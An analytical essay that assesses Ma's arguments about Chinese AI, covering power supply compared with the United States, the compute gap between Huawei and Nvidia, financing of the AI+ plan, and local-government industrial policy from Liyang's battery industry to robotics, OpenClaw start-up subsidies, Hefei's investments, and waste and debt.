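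In *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, Ma cited a forecast by the investment bank Macquarie that up to 2030 AI in China would need only 1 to 5% as much power as the country had added in the previous five years. For the United States the figure was 50 to 70%. Ma concluded that China had added "at least twenty times" what its AI sector would require. The multiple is 20 if AI needs 5% of the added power, and 100 if it needs 1%.

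By the same calculation, the United States has added between 1.4 and 2 times the power its AI will need. It could still run short, because AI has to share the new supply with other users. Suppose each country added 100 units and other users took 60. Chinese AI would need at most 5 of the remaining 40, while American AI would need 50 to 70 and fall 10 to 30 units short. "Twenty times" also overstates China's spare power, because homes, factories and electric cars already use much of what it added. In this example, the power left for Chinese AI would be at least eight times what it needs.

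A large data centre also needs a huge amount of power at a single site, and a surplus in another region is useless without lines to carry it. The Chinese firm Weijin Research, whose article Ma published in translation, noted that even the largest American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, while some companies are planning sites of up to 10 gigawatts.

Connecting to the grid also takes time. Yew and Wen cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and report that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The American shortage is therefore largely a matter of the grid and the time needed to expand it, which a comparison of national totals does not capture. Ma's conclusion that power constrains AI much more in the United States holds, though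 her ratio is too crude to show by how much.

### Chips and the compute gap

Ma argues that the United States needs more generation but that China needs more efficiency, because its own chips use so much electricity. She did not conclude that China was ahead. Weijin compared two systems from 2025. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 but drew 3.9 times the electricity, so each calculation took about 2.3 times as much. Subsidised data centres in China paid about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, against an average of 9.1 cents for American industry. At those prices, the electricity for a calculation cost roughly 40% more in China. This slightly understates China's disadvantage, because it compares a subsidised Chinese price with an ordinary American one and leaves out the extra cooling.

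A year later, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, they estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it used. They put its computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

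These findings support Ma's view that electricity is not what holds China back, but "efficiency" describes only part of the problem. Where power is plentiful, a more efficient chip mainly saves money. China also needs stronger chips and many more of them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, including chips it makes itself, and 72% to the United States.

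The gap also shows how far China is from the self-sufficiency Ma describes. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and that Chinese labs still trained their best models largely on Nvidia hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

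### Whether AI+ can work

Days after the plan appeared, Sheehan set out the cases for and against it, and leaned towards the case against. Local governments were short of cash because income from land sales had fallen. Private investors no longer trusted the government after the campaign against technology companies, and investment in Chinese AI firms had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. AI is also much harder to adopt than the services of the Internet+ years, when a restaurant only had to join an app to take orders and payments.

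But he noted that the richest cities still had money and that investors might be ready to return. China's factories are close to its hardware makers, which helps both test and improve products quickly. The plan also gives officials political cover to experiment, and may encourage courts to let AI companies train on copyrighted work.

Investors have since returned. Equity investment in Chinese AI had reached 282 billion yuan (about $42 billion) for the year by 21 August 2026, according to a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, reported by Ifeng. The two series come from different sources, but that alone can't explain so large a change. But much of the money went to a few developers of large models. Sheehan had argued that adoption would depend on specialised start-ups doing slow work inside other companies, and his doubts look stronger on this point. Zhipu earned 73.7% of its revenue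 in 2025 from installing models on customers' own systems. That share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026 as the company deliberately moved away from work that was costly to deliver and maintain, according to Zhang Yaqi.

Another obstacle is that customers pay little. Ma spoke to AI Proem after the 2025 WAIC, and the programme notes list as one of the topics that willingness to pay for large language models "isn't there". The figures for 2026 are better but still low. Ifeng reported that seven leading Chinese developers had combined annualised revenue of $10.7 billion, about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned together. Most ChatGPT users don't subscribe either, and only about 5% paid in 2025. But Chinese users who do pay are charged less. Zhang Yaqi lists a Zhipu subscription at 79 yuan (about $12) a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

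Low revenue fits Ma's account of a price-sensitive country whose government cares more about use than profit, but her account doesn't address who pays for the machines. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, and puts the whole effort at 15 to 20% of the American level. Even that is straining companies' finances. Ifeng reported that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later. AI is therefore cheap partly because shareholders are covering the cost for now.

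Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the apparent bubble is really industrial policy. State funds draw private money into the sectors that Beijing favours. Too many companies then make nearly the same product and weaken one another, a pattern the Chinese call involution. Investors lose money, but prices fall, the technology spreads, and the survivors are efficient enough to compete abroad. This happened with electric cars. About 500 ventures emerged between 2015 and 2019, roughly 400 later closed, and BYD went on to outsell Tesla.

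If this is right, Ma's "domestic competition" is partly a product of the state, and her contrast between competition and planning is less sharp than it sounds. The argument also casts doubt on her picture of a government that keeps good technology from dying too early. Wang found that only the top levels of the state are willing to wait for returns. A promising company can fail because it is slow, since local officials change posts every three to five years and want quick results, and more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back if a company misses a target such as a date for its stock market listing.

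But the state created only part of this competition. State funds and related institutions provided about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to Ifeng's account of the Rhodium study, and private giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance had their own reasons to compete on price. The state's share was much larger in chips and servers, at 47% before counting loans from mostly state-owned banks, so Wang's explanation fits hardware better than chatbots. The comparison with cars is also limited, because Chinese carmakers could build as many vehicles as they could sell, while AI companies need computing power for every customer, at home or abroad, and China is short of the chips that provide it.

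## Local government support and the example of Liyang

Ma's most detailed account of how Chinese cities and counties build an industry is about batteries. During a factory trip she arranged for energy executives in early 2026, she spent two days in Liyang, a county-level city in Jiangsu province about 80 minutes from Shanghai by high-speed train. Liyang used to attract wealthy tourists from the big cities. Ma reported that it now has more than 100 battery companies, with an output of over 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), and makes about 5% of the world's batteries for vehicles and power storage.

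### How Liyang became a battery city

More than a decade ago, officials in Liyang decided to move the local economy from farming and tourism to industry, and they chose batteries early. They then persuaded CATL, now the world's largest battery maker, to build one of its new plants there. According to Ma, Liyang also promised, as part of the agreement, to help CATL's suppliers relocate. With the suppliers close by, many companies could buy most of what they needed within a few hundred kilometres, which cut their costs and let them change designs faster. Each new supplier also made Liyang more useful to other battery companies.

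Nearly all the factories Ma visited were in industrial parks, areas where the local government provides a chosen industry with land, utilities, transport, housing, and links to research institutes and vocational schools. Officials plan each park with the main company and its suppliers, whereas governments elsewhere might mark out some land and wait for a buyer.

Liyang's newest offer to businesses is "1220", a set of targets for how fast officials process paperwork. They aim to register a business in one working day, complete a property transaction in two and issue construction permits in twenty. A company that took these steps one after another could start building after 23 working days, or a little over a month. Some start sooner, on conditional approvals, while officials finish the remaining paperwork. Ma says ordinary companies, not only national champions, get this treatment, but she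 gives no figures on how often officials meet the targets. The programme is too new to explain why CATL came to Liyang.

### Whether subsidies decide where companies go

Several counties, often in the same province, want the same battery and energy companies. Ma argues that they therefore compete on execution: how quickly they can prepare land, connect utilities and issue permits, and how well they can recruit and keep workers and researchers. She writes that subsidies matter but "rarely prove decisive".

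Ma's claim is plausible, because if every county offers similar money, money can't be what separates them. But subsidies may still be necessary, since a company might rule out a county that offered none before asking about permits. Prepared land, workers' housing and help for relocating suppliers also cost public money, so some of what Ma counts as execution is a subsidy in another form. Her hosts also had a motive to play down subsidies, since foreign governments put tariffs on subsidised exports.

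### Endurance before profit

Foreign visitors to Chinese factories ask when profit margins will improve. Ma said profit is rarely the main goal. Where companies share suppliers and know-how spreads quickly, high margins attract more competitors than thin ones do. Size brings bargaining power and experience, and makes a company harder to displace. Companies therefore try to survive and grow first, and expect good margins only once their position is secure. She named CATL and Huawei as rare examples of companies that had reached that stage.

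In batteries, involution (too many similar companies wearing one another down) might begin when one company's profits attract several rivals, each backed by a county. Together they build more factories than are needed to meet demand, and prices fall. No company wants to stop production, because its factories already exist and any price above the cost of materials and wages is better than no sale. Each company cuts its price again and works harder for less. Ma thinks the idea of involution "captures something real but incomplete", because it treats profit as the goal, while the companies she saw were trying to outlast one another.

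Thin margins may be less deliberate than Ma's account suggests. Overcapacity produces them whether or not anyone planned it, and managers may call them a strategy only after margins have collapsed. They also do not reliably keep rivals out, and Ma herself calls the solar industry a "bloody example" of what competition can do. They deter rivals least where local governments help pay for new factories, because officials who want jobs and tax revenue may support a plant that a private investor would refuse.

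A few months later, after her April trips, Ma wrote that companies with public money among their shareholders face strong pressure to become profitable quickly, because losing the people's capital is generally unacceptable. She wrote that profitability is "prized, often at the expense of growth", whereas in her account of Liyang, growth came first. The two accounts partly overlap, since she also wrote of Liyang that companies treat profit as a constraint, and a public fund can tolerate a thin margin more easily than a loss. But they conflict on whether Chinese companies sacrifice profit for growth or growth for profit, and Ma does not reconcile them.

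### From batteries to robots

Local governments are now using the same methods in robotics. Ma found that cities that had built up electric-car industries were recruiting makers of humanoid robots, because the two products share batteries, motors, sensors and much else. Liuzhou, a carmaking city in the southern region of Guangxi, has attracted UBTech, which sold more than 1,000 humanoids in 2025. The city owns part of UBTech through government-linked funds.

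The city also paid for a centre where people guide UBTech's robots through tasks to produce training data. Each task takes 200 to 300 hours of demonstration, and many of the recorded movements are unusable. The city plans to sell the data to other robotics companies and to use it to attract them. Ma asked whether data from one company's robots would work on another's, and was struck that this did not seem to be the main concern. It should be, because few other companies will buy data that works only on UBTech's robots. She expected some of these centres to prove temporary or wasteful as simulation and video replaced human demonstration. She thought local governments and investors would simply move their money to whatever worked better.

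National policies against involution now bar cities from openly offering selective tax rebates, cash or cheap land without legal authority or approval from above. Ma reports that many cities now buy shares in companies instead. She thinks this change slightly narrows the advantage of rich cities, which could once outspend the others.

### Support for AI start-ups

By October 2026 Ma was applying the argument to start-ups in general. Introducing his interview with her, Leong summed up her view in his own words, describing Chinese cities as "startup service providers" that raise the floor for every company and let the market choose winners. This means a city gives any new company the basics, and customers and investors then decide which ones grow.

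In Wuhan, for example, a development zone runs a platform that introduces young technology companies to investors. According to Yicai Global's *Wuhan Optics Valley's New Funding Platform Backs Six Hard-Tech Startups* (2026), the platform helped six of them find a combined 24 million yuan ($3.5 million) in potential investment.

The clearest examples in AI software come from the craze for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a browser and handle files. In one week of March 2026, six Chinese districts published draft support packages for OpenClaw (Cheng, 2026, *China's OpenClaw push*). Many of the packages targeted "one-person companies", whose founders use AI agents instead of staff.

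Longgang, the Shenzhen district that is home to Huawei, acted first. It offers solo founders three months of free computing power and a 30% subsidy on their use of large models, up to 1 million yuan a year, according to the district government's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'*. A founder would have to spend about 3.3 million yuan on models to receive the full subsidy, so few one-person companies are likely to come close. Promising projects could also receive up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in equity investment. The district also planned vouchers worth up to 2 million yuan a year for each company that buys AI agents, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese local governments roll out subsidies to attract OpenClaw AI developers* (2026).

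Hefei's high-tech zone offered up to 10 million yuan in a package that included computing vouchers, which companies can spend on rented computing power. In Wuxi, a one-person company that used local computing power could get up to 300,000 yuan a year.

These packages only partly fit Leong's summary. Free computing for every solo founder does raise the floor, but officials are picking winners when they decide which projects deserve 10 million yuan in equity.

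The packages also don't match what Ma saw in Liyang. Cheng found them almost identical and concluded that districts competed mainly on how much support they gave. That makes sense for software. A software founder doesn't need a construction permit or relocated suppliers, so a district has little to offer except money, computing power and cheap rooms. The founder can also leave when the free months run out, which CATL can't easily do.

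Cheng noticed that districts, which used to count companies and jobs, were starting to measure success by the number of agents running and the computing power they used. These figures are easy to inflate because an agent that runs all day adds to the total whether or not anyone needs its work. Unlike free computing, Longgang's 30% subsidy guards against this because the founder still pays most of the bill.

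Longgang presented its draft as part of the AI+ plan, even as national regulators and state media were warning about OpenClaw's security, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*.

### Hefei and its imitators

Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, is the city that other local governments most want to copy. It buys large stakes in companies and then helps them for years. It invested in the display maker BOE in 2008, the memory-chip maker CXMT at its founding in 2016, and the electric-car maker Nio in 2020, when Nio was losing a lot of money. Ma's accounts of Liyang and the April trips do not cover Hefei.

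After CXMT listed in Shanghai in July 2026, the roughly 30% stake held by companies and funds that Hefei owns was worth tens of billions of dollars, according to KrASIA's *Hefei's CXMT jackpot fuels China local governments' tech bets*. The city itself had chosen to back CXMT years before the listing.

Others are struggling to repeat this. Hundreds of municipalities want similar high-tech industries. A Chinese venture capitalist told Nikkei Asia, which first published the KrASIA article, that the few companies worth backing seldom move, so latecomers can attract only "second-tier projects". Analysts at the rating agency Fitch thought the key was having people who could judge the risk, and not every local government has them. A chip industry also takes longer to build than a local Party leader stays in office.

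### How far Liyang is a guide to AI

Ma chose Liyang because it had succeeded. She notes that other counties made the same bet but does not follow how they fared. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of Liyang's success came from the skill of its officials and how much from attracting CATL or being near Shanghai, in one of China's main carmaking regions. A county that issued permits just as quickly but did not attract CATL would be a better test of her argument.

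AI laboratories also choose their locations for other reasons. Jiang (2025), in *What Silicon Valley Learned in Shanghai*, lists the competition among Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou to be China's AI hub as a topic of an interview with Ma. Data from Ma's firm, Tech Buzz China, put Beijing well ahead. Seven of the twelve large-model developers covered in its *Forget the Leaderboard* (2026) are in Beijing, although two of those seven have since stopped competing to build the most advanced models.

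The same data suggest that leading universities are the reason. Beijing's Tsinghua University has more links to the researchers in the data than the next three universities combined. The most famous exception, DeepSeek, is in Hangzhou, where its founder went to university. A county that can build a park and housing in a few years still can't create a university of Tsinghua's standing.

Ma said in 2023 that generative AI required heavy investment with no known outcome, and in April she added that Chinese investors find it very hard to fund such work for years. She thought robotics suited China better because everyone can see what the machines are for. By her reasoning, Liyang is a good guide to robotics and AI hardware but a poor guide to the laboratories that build large models.

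### Waste and debt

Some of the clearest waste has also been in AI hardware. Wang reports that companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Under a national plan, such work was supposed to go to western provinces, where power is cheap, but many of the projects were elsewhere. Many data centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Meanwhile, China's leading AI developers were short of good chips.

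More than 150 humanoid robot manufacturers entered the market within two years of national guidelines issued in late 2023. Wang also cites the roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed or deregistered over two years. That figure is weaker evidence, since many young companies fail in any country and some of these may have had little to do with AI beyond the name.

Local governments are taking these risks with strained finances. For years they built roads and property with money raised through local government financing vehicles, which are companies set up to borrow for them. The International Monetary Fund put the vehicles' debt at 71.4 trillion yuan ($10.5 trillion) in 2025, according to KrASIA. AI did not cause that debt, but some of the same vehicles now invest in start-ups. State enterprises and government-run funds supplied 74% of the money that Chinese venture capital and private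 equity funds raised in the first half of 2026.

The home-appliance maker Dreame is an example of how local government support can go wrong. Its affiliates launched dozens of ventures, from robots to electric motorbikes, with money from funds that Dreame managed and local governments across China backed. Some of the ventures had hardly sold anything. In June 2026 the State Council ruled that counties and districts should in principle set up no new investment funds. The rule covers places at Liyang's level and partly restricts the approach Ma had described in April, when cities were taking shares in companies instead of giving them subsidies.

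Wang doubts that Beijing will do much more to stop overcapacity, because overcapacity makes technology cheap and spreads it. Ma would respond that money alone does not produce a place like Liyang. She wrote that such systems are extremely hard to copy once they exist, even where land or labour is cheaper. Hefei's imitators also have public money but have not matched its results, which supports her argument. So does the failure of Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt in 2025 despite billions in investment and support from several governments.

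These cases show that subsidies are not enough on their own, but they do not show that subsidies rarely decide the outcome. Nor do they show whether the successes were worth the cost. Hefei has gains to weigh against its failures, but a county that backed the wrong robot maker has only a loss, even if the competition it paid for made robots cheaper for everyone else.
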